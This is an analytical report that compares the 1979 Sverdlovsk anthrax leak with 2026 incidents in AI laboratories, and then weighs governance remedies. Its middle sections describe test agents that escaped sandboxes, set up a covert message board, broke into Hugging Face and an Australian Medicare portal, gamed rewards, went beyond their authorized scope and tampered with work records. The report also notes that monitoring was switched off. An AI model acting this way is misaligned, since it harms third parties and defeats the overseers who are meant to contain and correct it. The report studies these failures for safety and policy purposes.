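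Twelve years earlier the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations had shown that it would not. Bostrom imagined that this calculation had been the mistaken one, a scenario he called "Castle Bravissimo". It looks like Type 0, but Bostrom argued that a variant would fit Type 2a. If the scientists had known of a 1 percent chance of ignition and had needed ten more years to rule it out, the project's leaders might still have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Nobody would have sought the catastrophe, but rivalry would have given the leaders a reason to run the risk. Bostrom used the term "risk externalities" for risks that one party takes and others bear.

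The Sverdlovsk leak was much the same. Soviet leaders ran a dangerous plant, people who had no say lived downwind, and the program's defenders pointed to a foreign rival. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in the book that Bangor Daily News described, argue that a mistaken belief in an American anthrax weapon seems to have prompted Soviet officials to make more of their own, and that this may have led to a "massive expansion" of the anthrax program. If so, rivalry increased the amount of dangerous work, though no record shows that pressure to produce more contributed to the fault of 2 April.

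The comparison holds even though the American program had closed by then, because a mistaken fear can still push a government into taking risks. The German bomb project was also much less advanced than the Americans feared. Bostrom cites an account by Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, which suggests that Hitler lost some of his enthusiasm for the bomb after hearing that a chain reaction might run out of control.

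The domestic lobbying is more of a problem. Bostrom separated bad luck from coordination failure by asking whether the actors would have gone ahead even with adequate coordination. General Smirnov would probably have wanted to save his program even if Moscow could have checked that the Americans had stopped. In a note on particle accelerators, Bostrom acknowledged that officials who fund research may value it more, and safety less, than the public that pays for it, and he treated this as a coordination problem too. Soviet biology would be an extreme example. But he made the point to explain why his physics experiment was not purely Type 0, and his definition of Type 2a does not mention it.

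An accidental release from a deliberate state program therefore fits Type 2a of Bostrom's typology if rivalry drove the program and the agent could devastate civilization. A smallpox leak into an unvaccinated world might have qualified. The anthrax leak falls short of the second condition by a factor of ten million and probably meets the first only in part.

### Why the two classifications disagree

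The leak was both an accident and a product of misuse, but it fits none of Bostrom's four types. Bostrom sorts technologies by who could use them to cause devastation and why they would. The categories of accident, misuse and structural risk sort harms of any size by how they come about. A careless worker who infects one colleague has caused an accident, but the technology in that laboratory may belong to none of the four types. A technology could also belong to one of those types before it had harmed anyone.

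Even for very large harms, Bostrom's typology divides cases differently from the scheme of accident, misuse and structural risk. A cult that releases a deadly virus and a state that launches a first strike are both committing misuse, but Bostrom put the cult under Type 1, which depends on how many people can get the weapon, and the state under Type 2a, which depends on what a few governments stand to gain. He also split accidents between Type 0 and the version of Type 2a in Castle Bravissimo.

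Some accidents do not seem to fit any of Bostrom's types. Suppose a well-meaning vaccine laboratory, with no rival to beat, carelessly released a known virus that killed a billion people. This would not be Type 1, because nobody wanted the deaths, or Type 0, because the danger was not hidden. Bostrom might answer that a laboratory which gains profit or prestige while exposing the whole world to risk is part of a coordination problem, as he said of risk-takers in general. That would stretch Type 2a to cover ordinary carelessness, which is what most people mean by a laboratory accident.

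The schemes overlap most on structural risk. Bostrom worried about technology that would let one side destroy the other's nuclear forces in a first strike, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe used almost the same example, in which artificial intelligence helps a state find its enemy's missiles and submarines. In both accounts, fear could push even a defensive government to act first. The overlap is unsurprising because Dafoe worked at the institute that Bostrom directed, and Bostrom thanked him for comments on the paper. Bostrom suggested a race to build machine superintelligence as a real case that could resemble Castle Bravissimo. A leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it was safe and losing its lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

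## Do accidents in AI laboratories cross the same categories?

No AI accident has come near Bostrom's threshold for devastation, and the best-documented one killed nobody. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped the computers meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. OpenAI had told the agents to hack because it was testing how well they could do it, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

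On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, worked on it with METR's staff.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

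OpenAI was running ExploitGym, 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The company runs such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. It switched off safeguards that protect its public products to see the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. They could use an internal server to install software packages.

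Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The other, a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, caused most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

The trouble began two months earlier, in a training run rather than a hacking test. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using material it could not reach. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agent tried to get past the network restrictions and failed. Within days other agents were leaving notes for one another on the package server, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at the time, but the leaders who handled the July response did not know how much the agents were communicating.

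On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the package server, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, closed the routes it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

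The next day OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks, and by that evening some of them had built a new message board. METR counted about 1,200 agents that used it over the next five days and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

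The agents were trying to pass the test. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. On average, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. Some of the unsolved tasks had no solution, and were included because ExploitGym's designers could not always tell whether a weakness was exploitable.

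METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers within hours of setting up the board. But the agents had read the published description of ExploitGym, and they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions as a motive, though it also describes the agents' worry about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

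Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without naming the attacker. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's systems prompted an investigation. The next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July.

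### Accident, misalignment, misuse or pressure

The incident meets the definition of an accident, since the containment system and the agents both behaved in ways that OpenAI did not intend. It also had ordinary causes. OpenAI had software that monitored its models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company later found that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

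OpenAI also measured how often agents compromised infrastructure when it gave them the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. That reduction matters when a company runs so many agents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of 20,000 agents has a one-in-10,000 chance of breaking out. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 percent. If the chance for each agent falls a hundredfold, the total falls to about 2 percent. The calculation treats the agents as independent, but one agent's discovery could reach hundreds of others through the board, so the first escape mattered more than any later one.

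"Accident" covers both a filter that somebody left off and an AI agent that looks for a way out, because nobody intended either. But unlike the filter, some of the agents had enough information about what their operators wanted to recognize that they were going too far. One agent's reasoning noted that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope", and it continued, while other agents called the activity unethical and withdrew. METR also found agents that joined the attack despite recognizing that it was outside their task. Continuing in this way is usually called misalignment, which Google DeepMind's classification treats as a separate kind of risk but which the categories of accident, misuse and structural risk do not name.

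It is harder to say how far the agents acted knowingly. A model's written reasoning is useful evidence but may not show everything that drives its behavior. In one case an agent stopped because nobody had authorized an attack on a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. It had misjudged who could authorize what, which is a different fault from ignoring a known prohibition.

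OpenAI traced part of the behavior to training. In reinforcement learning, a model receives rewards for successful results and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned them. During one training run, agents probed their surroundings more and more often when their proper tools failed, and some received rewards for it. One agent that had to recreate a piece of software broke into the testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward. OpenAI did not mean to teach this, so the misalignment was partly the result of an earlier accident.

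Misuse is a poor description of what happened, although OpenAI was deliberately testing offensive ability. Its stated purpose was to learn what safeguards its models needed, and nothing in the published accounts contradicts that. The closest comparison in biology is the lawful vaccine laboratory that Compound 19's officials claimed to run. OpenAI warned that other people may misuse similar abilities by deliberately using them for attacks.

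The case for a structural cause depends on whether competition made the tests less careful. OpenAI could have prevented this attack on its own, so the attack was not mainly structural by the one-actor test. The company already had the monitoring software, and it could have kept the tests off after 5 July until it understood what the agents had been doing.

Pressure to release products might still explain why the tests resumed after two days, or staff may have believed that they had fixed the fault. No published document shows which explanation is right. OpenAI did not plan to launch the research model, so a launch date for it cannot have been the reason. Commercial demand may have influenced the company's earlier decision to train for persistence. Customers want agents that finish long jobs without help, and OpenAI says that persistence is valuable but can make misalignment worse. The influence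 of demand is an inference from what customers want, and neither investigation reported it as a finding.

In response, OpenAI paused some training of models intended for release, kept its largest planned training run on hold for a time and moved staff to security work, at what it called "significant cost and delays to frontier research". A company under competitive pressure would have reason to put off such measures until an incident forced it to act. But OpenAI did take them, so competition had not made caution impossible.

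### Similar incidents elsewhere

Similar incidents are not rare at other AI companies, which suggests that OpenAI's managers were not unusually careless. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Axios noted that Meta had also reported intrusions into real-world systems during testing. METR had already documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

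Some cases look like plain mistakes by the people who designed the tests. Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI models, describes one in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. It gave a made-up target a name that turned out to belong to a real website, and the test environment had internet access. In most runs the models stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful they tried to get into the real site. Checking the name more carefully or cutting off internet access would have prevented this.

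Other cases happened at organizations that do not sell AI models. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its tests had carried out malicious activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It notified GitHub and the users the agents had interacted with, and said that its test design had contributed to some degree. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, describes three events in October 2026 in which agents tested by another organization, Trajectory Labs, probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. The agents got no private data.

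The British institute has no product to rush to market, so its incident shows that this kind of failure can happen without competition. The Lanzhou leak showed the same for bacteria. These organizations share the same technology: capable agents, connected computers and tests that reward success. Competition could still affect the risk indirectly by speeding up the development of the models that everyone has to test.

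### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent also broke into an Australian government website, and this case is harder to blame on the design of a hacking test because the agent's task was to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

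After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed past tests and discovered the breach, which it had recorded by 12 August. It notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, by email on 10 September, 29 days later. The email went to an address for public reports of security problems, and staff did not see it until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

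The delay between the breach and the email is often given as 84 days. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) implies this figure by dating the access to 18 June and the email to 10 September. The first date is in American time and the second in Australian time, so the delay was 83 days when counted in a single time zone. Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the weakness still existed, so for almost three months anyone else who found it could have used it.

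OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney two explanations for the delay. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he says the company wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying that people thought of it as a technical situation and wanted to contact technical counterparts. Both explanations are plausible, but they come from the company whose conduct the inquiry was examining. Kwon apologized, and OpenAI reported a later breach in New South Wales within 48 hours.

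As with OpenAI's sandboxes, the unauthorized access fits both accident and misalignment. The late warning was a separate failure by people. Unlike the access, it involved a choice, because staff knew by August that an agent had entered a government system and decided when and how to tell its owner.

### Commercial and national-security pressure

AI laboratories face commercial pressure from rivals for customers, investors and staff, and national-security pressure from governments that fear a foreign power will get ahead. People often call both "the race". A national law could make every company in one country slow down together, but the fear of a foreign rival could remain or grow.

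Laboratory leaders acknowledge that slowing down alone is hard. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, according to a summary by the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it. The other two steps need rivals to agree, as one would expect from the structural perspective.

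This is evidence about the pressure executives say they feel, and they have interests of their own. A company near the front could benefit from rules that slow everyone, and an executive can blame competition for choices the company was free to make differently. But Anthropic and OpenAI compete with each other, so their leaders' descriptions of the same problem are somewhat more credible together than either would be alone.

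There is plenty of evidence that national-security pressure exists:

- The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and presents global dominance in AI as a matter of national security.
- In the summer of 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.
- In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws and argued that burdensome ones would help China.
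- In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered burdensome, and described the country as being in a race with its adversaries.

None of this shows that fear of China affected a decision about ExploitGym. OpenAI cites reward hacking (getting rewards in unintended ways), persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorized communication, and agents that adopted one another's goals. It also blames missing safeguards and a slow response to warnings. METR's main findings concern how the agents reasoned, cooperated and tampered with records of their work. Neither account lists national-security or commercial pressure as a cause.

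This silence is weak evidence that pressure played no part. METR investigated the agents' behavior, not the managers' reasons for running the tests as they did. OpenAI had little reason to blame its commercial ambitions, and said it was still reviewing how its staff had responded to the warnings. Testing for pressure would require the messages in which people decided to continue the run on 27 June and to restart tests on 7 July. If those people mentioned a deadline, a rival or a government customer, the structural explanation would become much stronger.

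Companies that want lighter regulation can benefit from warning about a foreign rival, as General Smirnov probably did. But his rival had already closed its biological weapons program, whereas Chinese companies such as DeepSeek are developing advanced AI. Warnings about a rival are therefore better founded in AI than they were in biological weapons after 1969, although arguments based on them can still be unsound.

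National-security concerns could also make laboratories more careful. Governments worry about AI-assisted hacking, and the British institute tests models partly for that reason. This pressure leads to more tests of dangerous abilities, which may reduce the risk from released models but increase the risk of accidents during testing.

### The comparison with 1979

The incidents of 2026 allow a closer comparison with Sverdlovsk than Hendrycks and colleagues could make in 2023.

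| | Sverdlovsk | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | State secret; the KGB took the medical records | Detailed reports, with limits on outside access | No notice to the agency for 29 days after OpenAI recorded the breach |
| Legality | Very likely part of a breach of the BWC | Testing apparently lawful; Alabama investigating | Government considering whether the access broke Australian law |
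| Known deaths | At least 66 | None | None |
| Time to disclosure | 13 years until Yeltsin's admission | 10 days from the first intrusion until OpenAI disclosed its role | 83 days until OpenAI emailed the agency |
| Who investigated | Soviet officials, then Meselson's team | OpenAI, Hugging Face, and METR with Redwood | OpenAI, then the Australian government and parliament |
| Could it act by itself? | No, the wind carried the spores | Yes, while its computers ran | Yes, while its computers ran |

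The difference in deaths affects how easily an accident can be hidden, as well as the scale of the harm. Sick people arrived in Sverdlovsk's hospitals within days, so the Soviet government could hide the cause but not the outbreak. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered its breach if OpenAI had not written. When an AI agent reads files and leaves, the laboratory that ran it may hold the only good record. Outsiders may then depend on the developer's honesty even more than Sverdlovsk's residents depended on the army's.

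Hugging Face, the victim, had its own evidence. It detected the attack, disclosed it and published a technical account on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's full report. The matching credentials connected the two companies' records, much as gravestones and autopsy notes had let Meselson's team check the KGB's list. OpenAI would have found it difficult to deny its part once the companies had compared records.

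The cases differ greatly in legality. No treaty comparable to the BWC bans tests of AI hacking ability. Many countries make it a crime to enter someone else's computer without permission, but laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act are written for people who do so intentionally. An AI agent is not a person, and no employee appears to have wanted the attacks. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over Hugging Face, and other states have asked the company to preserve documents, so it may still face legal consequences.

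The outside investigation started much sooner than Meselson's, but it had some of the same weaknesses as his 1986 visit to Moscow, when his hosts chose the evidence. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They could not question the research model. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. It disclosed that it had considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and said that it stood by its conclusions.

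Readers on the forum LessWrong, where the investigators posted *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, made a stronger version of this criticism. Some argued that the scope was far too narrow, because agents had been misbehaving since May and attacked OpenAI's own systems later in July. One said an investigation should not count as independent if the company being investigated can edit the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back. Others objected that METR had relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models to read the agents' records, although GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. In at least one case, a model that METR used for this work understated plainly deceptive behavior.

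These objections limit what METR's account can establish about causes before 7 July and about OpenAI's management, but they weaken its central findings much less. METR had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of the message board. OpenAI invited the team back twice to fill gaps. Meselson had no comparable access in 1986.

The greatest difference is that an AI agent can act by itself. If a worker had put the filter back at Compound 19, the spores would not have searched for another way out. OpenAI closed the routes it had found on 5 and 6 July, but by the evening of 8 July agents had found another way to communicate. Repairing the immediate fault may therefore achieve less in AI testing than in a biological laboratory. The agents could also divide up the work, recruit others and use what earlier agents had left behind. On 19 July a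 different research model found material from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator access to the package server.

An escaped agent is also easier to stop than spores while it runs on its developer's computers. Nobody could recall the anthrax once it was in the air, but OpenAI controlled the computers these agents ran on, and activity on the message board fell sharply after many of their runs ended on 12 July. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that it had shut down the research model's family and locked away its files, although staff found another version and shut it down on 29 July. This advantage would be much smaller if an agent copied itself to computers outside the company, but neither OpenAI's account nor METR's main findings report that happening in this case.

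### The view that AI is a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades as people learned to use them. They expect people to keep control of AI through familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. On this skeptical view, the Hugging Face attack was a serious security failure, and the remedy is better security.

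Much of the evidence supports them. OpenAI had connected its isolated machines to a shared server, left monitoring off and given agents tasks that nobody could complete. The harm was limited, and the measures that might have prevented it already existed. Kwon described the Medicare breach as "not super-sophisticated". Several readers of METR's account also blamed ExploitGym, because it told agents to hack but gave many of them no legitimate way to succeed. Few companies would set up an agent like that for a customer.

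The incidents are harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that an unreliable system will fail in less important settings before anyone trusts it with something critical, so that developers can catch the problem early. Testing was the less important setting here, and the agents still reached real companies and a government. Testers can rely on that process only if failures during tests stay inside the laboratory and change what people do. At OpenAI, signs of the problem had been accumulating since May.

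Not every agent was taking a hacking test. The one that tried to get round its restrictions on 8 May had been asked to complete a spreadsheet, and the one that entered the Medicare portal was researching medical spending. OpenAI has now told more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents. The skeptics' explanation becomes more convincing if most of those incidents began in tests that instructed agents to hack, but changing the tests will remove much less of the risk if many began with ordinary work.

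## What does each category tell a government to do?

A government that calls a disaster an accident will usually buy better equipment, write stricter procedures and train its staff. If it calls the disaster misuse, it will ban the activity and punish the people responsible. If it blames pressure from rivals, it has to reach an agreement with them, and each side will want a way to check that the other complies. The Sverdlovsk leak was an accident and a product of misuse, and competition played a smaller part. A government that acted on only one of these descriptions would have left the rest of the danger in place, as the Soviet government did.

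### The move to Stepnogorsk

When Yeltsin admitted the leak in 1992, he said he had learned that the laboratories he thought the army was scrapping had simply moved elsewhere. Alibek writes in *Biohazard* that in 1981 Brezhnev approved moving the anthrax production to Stepnogorsk, a closed town in northern Kazakhstan. The new plant opened about ten kilometers from the town in 1982, and Alibek ran it until Biopreparat transferred him to Moscow in 1987. Zilinskas also describes Stepnogorsk as the replacement for Sverdlovsk.

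The move made a repeat of the 1979 deaths less likely, because a leak in the steppe outside a small town would have reached far fewer people than one in a city of 1.2 million. But the new plant had the same purpose and broke the same treaty. It was also harder for outsiders to recognize, because production had passed from an army base to Biopreparat, which could claim to be civilian.

Soviet leaders knew what the plant was for, and they chose the remedy that let them keep the program. The response people want can shape how they classify a disaster. An organization that wants to keep working has a reason to call one an accident, because safety engineering is the only one of the three remedies that lets the work continue.

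The Stepnogorsk plant lost its purpose only when it passed to newly independent Kazakhstan, which had little interest in biological weapons. In 1995 Kazakhstan let a team led by the American diplomat Andy Weber inspect the plant.

Prohibition and punishment would have been hard to apply in 1979 because the wrongdoer was the state. Article IV of the BWC requires each party to prevent forbidden work on its own territory, which helps against a cult or a rogue scientist, but the Soviet government would have had to prosecute itself. As far as is publicly known, no court has tried anyone for the weapons program or the 66 deaths.

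### Complaints and declarations

Other governments could have acted through the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States tried to consult Moscow under Article V in 1980 by requesting talks, and Moscow answered with the false claim that tainted meat had caused the outbreak. Washington never took Sverdlovsk to the UN Security Council under Article VI, where it would have faced a Soviet veto.

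The treaty's review conferences in 1986 and 1991 made the Article V procedure more definite, so that any party can call a meeting of all the others to hear a complaint. Cuba did so in 1997, when it accused the United States of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft. Russia did so in 2022 over American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. Neither meeting reached agreement. Russia then became the first country to use Article VI, but only China voted with it in the Security Council. Both accusers got a hearing, but the procedures provided no neutral inspectors to settle the facts.

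The UN secretary-general can send investigators when a government reports that someone has used biological weapons. A leak does not count as use, so even today investigators would probably not get into a plant like Compound 19 under this power.

The 1986 review conference also created annual declarations, known as confidence-building measures, which the parties expanded in 1991. They cover high-containment laboratories, biodefense research, vaccine factories, unusual outbreaks of disease and past weapons programs. An honest declaration could reveal either an accident or a forbidden program. But no inspector checks the forms, and for decades fewer than half of the parties sent one in. The Soviet Union submitted declarations from 1987, while Biopreparat was still working on weapons.

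### The protocol that failed in 2001

The defectors' revelations persuaded many governments that the treaty needed inspections. A group of government experts examined 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993 and concluded that a combination of them could help, although none would be enough alone. In 1995 the parties began to negotiate a binding protocol. The 2001 draft would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to some of them, and allow investigations when another party alleged a breach.

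The talks stopped after the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations on 25 July 2001 that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. He argued that the protocol would not catch cheaters and that visits would endanger biodefense secrets and companies' confidential information.

Mahley pointed to a real difficulty. A vaccine factory and a weapons plant can use the same tanks, freezers and filters, so an inspector has to judge the purpose of the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5,000 sites worldwide could do forbidden work and five of them are doing it. If inspectors recognize 80 percent of the guilty sites but also wrongly suspect 2 percent of the innocent ones, they will accuse four guilty sites and about 100 innocent ones, so an accused site has only about a 4 percent chance of being guilty.

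The result is much better if inspectors look only at plants big enough to make tons of an agent. With 50 such plants and the same five cheaters, they would find four and wrongly accuse about one, so an accused plant would have an 82 percent chance of being guilty. A protocol would therefore have been more useful against a plant like Stepnogorsk than against a small modern laboratory.

American secrecy made it harder to separate principle from self-interest in the US position on inspections. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that the United States had built a small production plant from commercial equipment to learn whether a terrorist could do the same undetected. The experiment supported Mahley's claim that inspectors could miss a determined cheater. It also suggested that the United States had projects it would not want to explain to foreign inspectors.

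Supporters of a protocol answered that inspections can deter cheating without catching everyone. If a secret program faced a 10 percent chance of exposure each year, the chance over ten years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. In the two-player model, this lowers the value of cheating while the other side complies. But it works only if exposure has consequences for the cheater, and Gorbachev kept denying the program after repeated Western protests with few consequences. The Chemical Weapons Convention has had inspectors since 1997, yet Britain accused Russia of using an undeclared nerve agent on British soil in 2018, which Russia denies.

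### Another attempt at verification

In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with verification back on the agenda. By the end of the group's August session, delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva. One five-day session remained, scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026.

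That percentage measures the amount of text and overstates the progress on verification. The draft only proposes another working group to discuss inspections, and in August delegates were still arguing over what that group could consider and whether any arrangement could be legally binding. The United States questioned the words "legally binding" on the opening day. India wanted any system to apply equally to every party.

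The group decides by consensus, so an unrelated dispute can block verification. The hardest dispute is over trade. Some importing countries want to challenge governments that refuse to export biological equipment, while exporters want to keep that decision for themselves. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, although Russia's foreign minister called for a binding protocol a month later. Objections to other parts of the text do not prove that the call was insincere, but they hold up the negotiations either way.

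Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". A few delegates have privately wondered whether a different forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks the Geneva Protocol of 1925 would be an obvious choice. Because that treaty covers only the use of biological weapons, it could help investigate attacks but would do little about leaks from plants that make them.

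President Trump suggested a different approach in his September 2025 speech to the UN General Assembly. He proposed verifying the BWC with an AI system that everyone could trust, but did not explain how it would work. Software might compare governments' declarations with satellite images, trade records and scientific papers, and flag sites where the declarations do not match the other evidence. In the example of 5,000 sites, if this cut the share of innocent sites that inspectors suspect from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, the chance that a suspected site was guilty would rise from 4 percent to about 29 percent.

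Even then, somebody would have to visit the accused sites. AI would also be least useful where a government hides the most, because a closed military base publishes little for it to analyze. And the parties would need to trust whoever chose the data and built the model. Russia is unlikely to accept an American system's results about its military institutes, and the United States would probably reject those of a Russian one.

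### Measures that do not depend on the label

Governments argued for thirteen years about what had happened in Sverdlovsk. Measures that help whichever explanation is true have an advantage, because governments can adopt them before agreeing on the cause. They include legal protection for whistleblowers, outside investigators, mandatory incident reports and hotlines between rivals.

Protecting whistleblowers could help with all three categories, because an insider could report a missing filter, a forbidden weapon or a manager who cuts corners to beat a competitor. The Soviet Union offered no such protection, and Pasechnik had to defect to tell his story. Russia jailed and prosecuted the chemist Vil Mirzayanov after he revealed a secret nerve agent program in 1992, and dropped the case only in 1994. Legal protection does little when the state is the wrongdoer and controls the courts. It also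 doesn't help people who don't know what their work is for, and most employees of the Soviet program didn't know.

Outside investigators can look into both what went wrong and what the facility was for on the same visit. Meselson's team established the source of the spores but could not enter the building, so the work done there is still in doubt. The right to enter matters more than the investigators' skill, because a government that can withdraw its invitation can also influence the investigation.

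The international health rules in force in 1979 required governments to report only a few diseases, such as cholera and plague, and anthrax was not one of them. Newer rules, in force since 2007, cover any event that might become an international emergency, whatever its origin. A government has to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing such an event. The unanswered questions about the death in Irkutsk show how easily a government can give too little information without facing a penalty.

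Military sites are often exempt as well. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, but they left the reporting of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary.

Moscow and Washington had had a hotline since 1963, and in 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of certain nuclear weapons accidents. Nothing similar covered biological weapons. Extending the agreement to them might not have helped, because a Soviet leader who reported an anthrax leak would have been admitting to a treaty breach.

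Remedies for accidents and misuse conflict in every reporting system. People report faults more readily if nobody punishes them, but deterring deliberate wrongdoing requires punishment. American aviation has partly solved this. Since the 1970s, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Under a similar rule for laboratories, governments would forgive honest faults and punish concealment heavily. This would not have persuaded Compound 19's commanders to report their fault, because they would also have had to reveal the weapons program.

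### What governments now ask of AI companies

AI companies run mostly lawful programs, so they have less reason to hide a fault than the Soviet army did. By late 2026, the main measures that governments and companies had adopted or promised covered the three categories unevenly.

| Measure | Accident | Misuse | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Main target, through internal controls and audits | Monitoring of cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Shared standards, but no limits on competition |
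| Evaluators inside laboratories | Can watch tests while they run | Might notice concealment by managers | Helps only if rivals accept them too |
| Federal access to models before release | Misses accidents during internal testing | Main target, especially hacking | Little effect |
| EU and state reporting duties | Main target, after the event | Can provide evidence for regulators | Same duty for competitors under one law |
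| US–China incident channel | Could explain an escaped agent | Cannot punish anyone | Main target, by reducing fear between rivals |

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers. Companies monitor their models and try to stop them from hacking into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor tests them again, and an independent committee of the board makes sure managers fix the problems.

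These are sensible remedies for an accident like the Hugging Face attack, where OpenAI had monitoring software but did not run it. But the accord is voluntary and sets no common testing method, and each company works with its own auditor instead of one the government appoints. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

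A defender of the accord could reply that companies know their systems better than officials do, and that a law written in 2026 might be out of date within a year. That is a good reason to let companies choose their technical methods, but a poor reason to let them decide whether to disclose failures.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to admit outside evaluators to their laboratories. An evaluator with daily access could have seen the alert of 27 June and asked why the tests resumed on 7 July, while METR arrived weeks later and saw only the dates OpenAI chose. But evaluators who depend on a company for access may hesitate to criticize it, and a company that falls behind its competitors could end the arrangement. A law requiring every frontier laboratory to admit evaluators would ease both problems, but only in the country that passed it.

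Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that a June federal order also seeks earlier access to advanced models, a month before publication, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. A month may be enough to find out whether criminals could use a model for hacking. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage.

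### Who has to report an AI incident?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay. An accompanying voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. It is less clear how these duties apply to a research model that a company tests in California and never offers in Europe.

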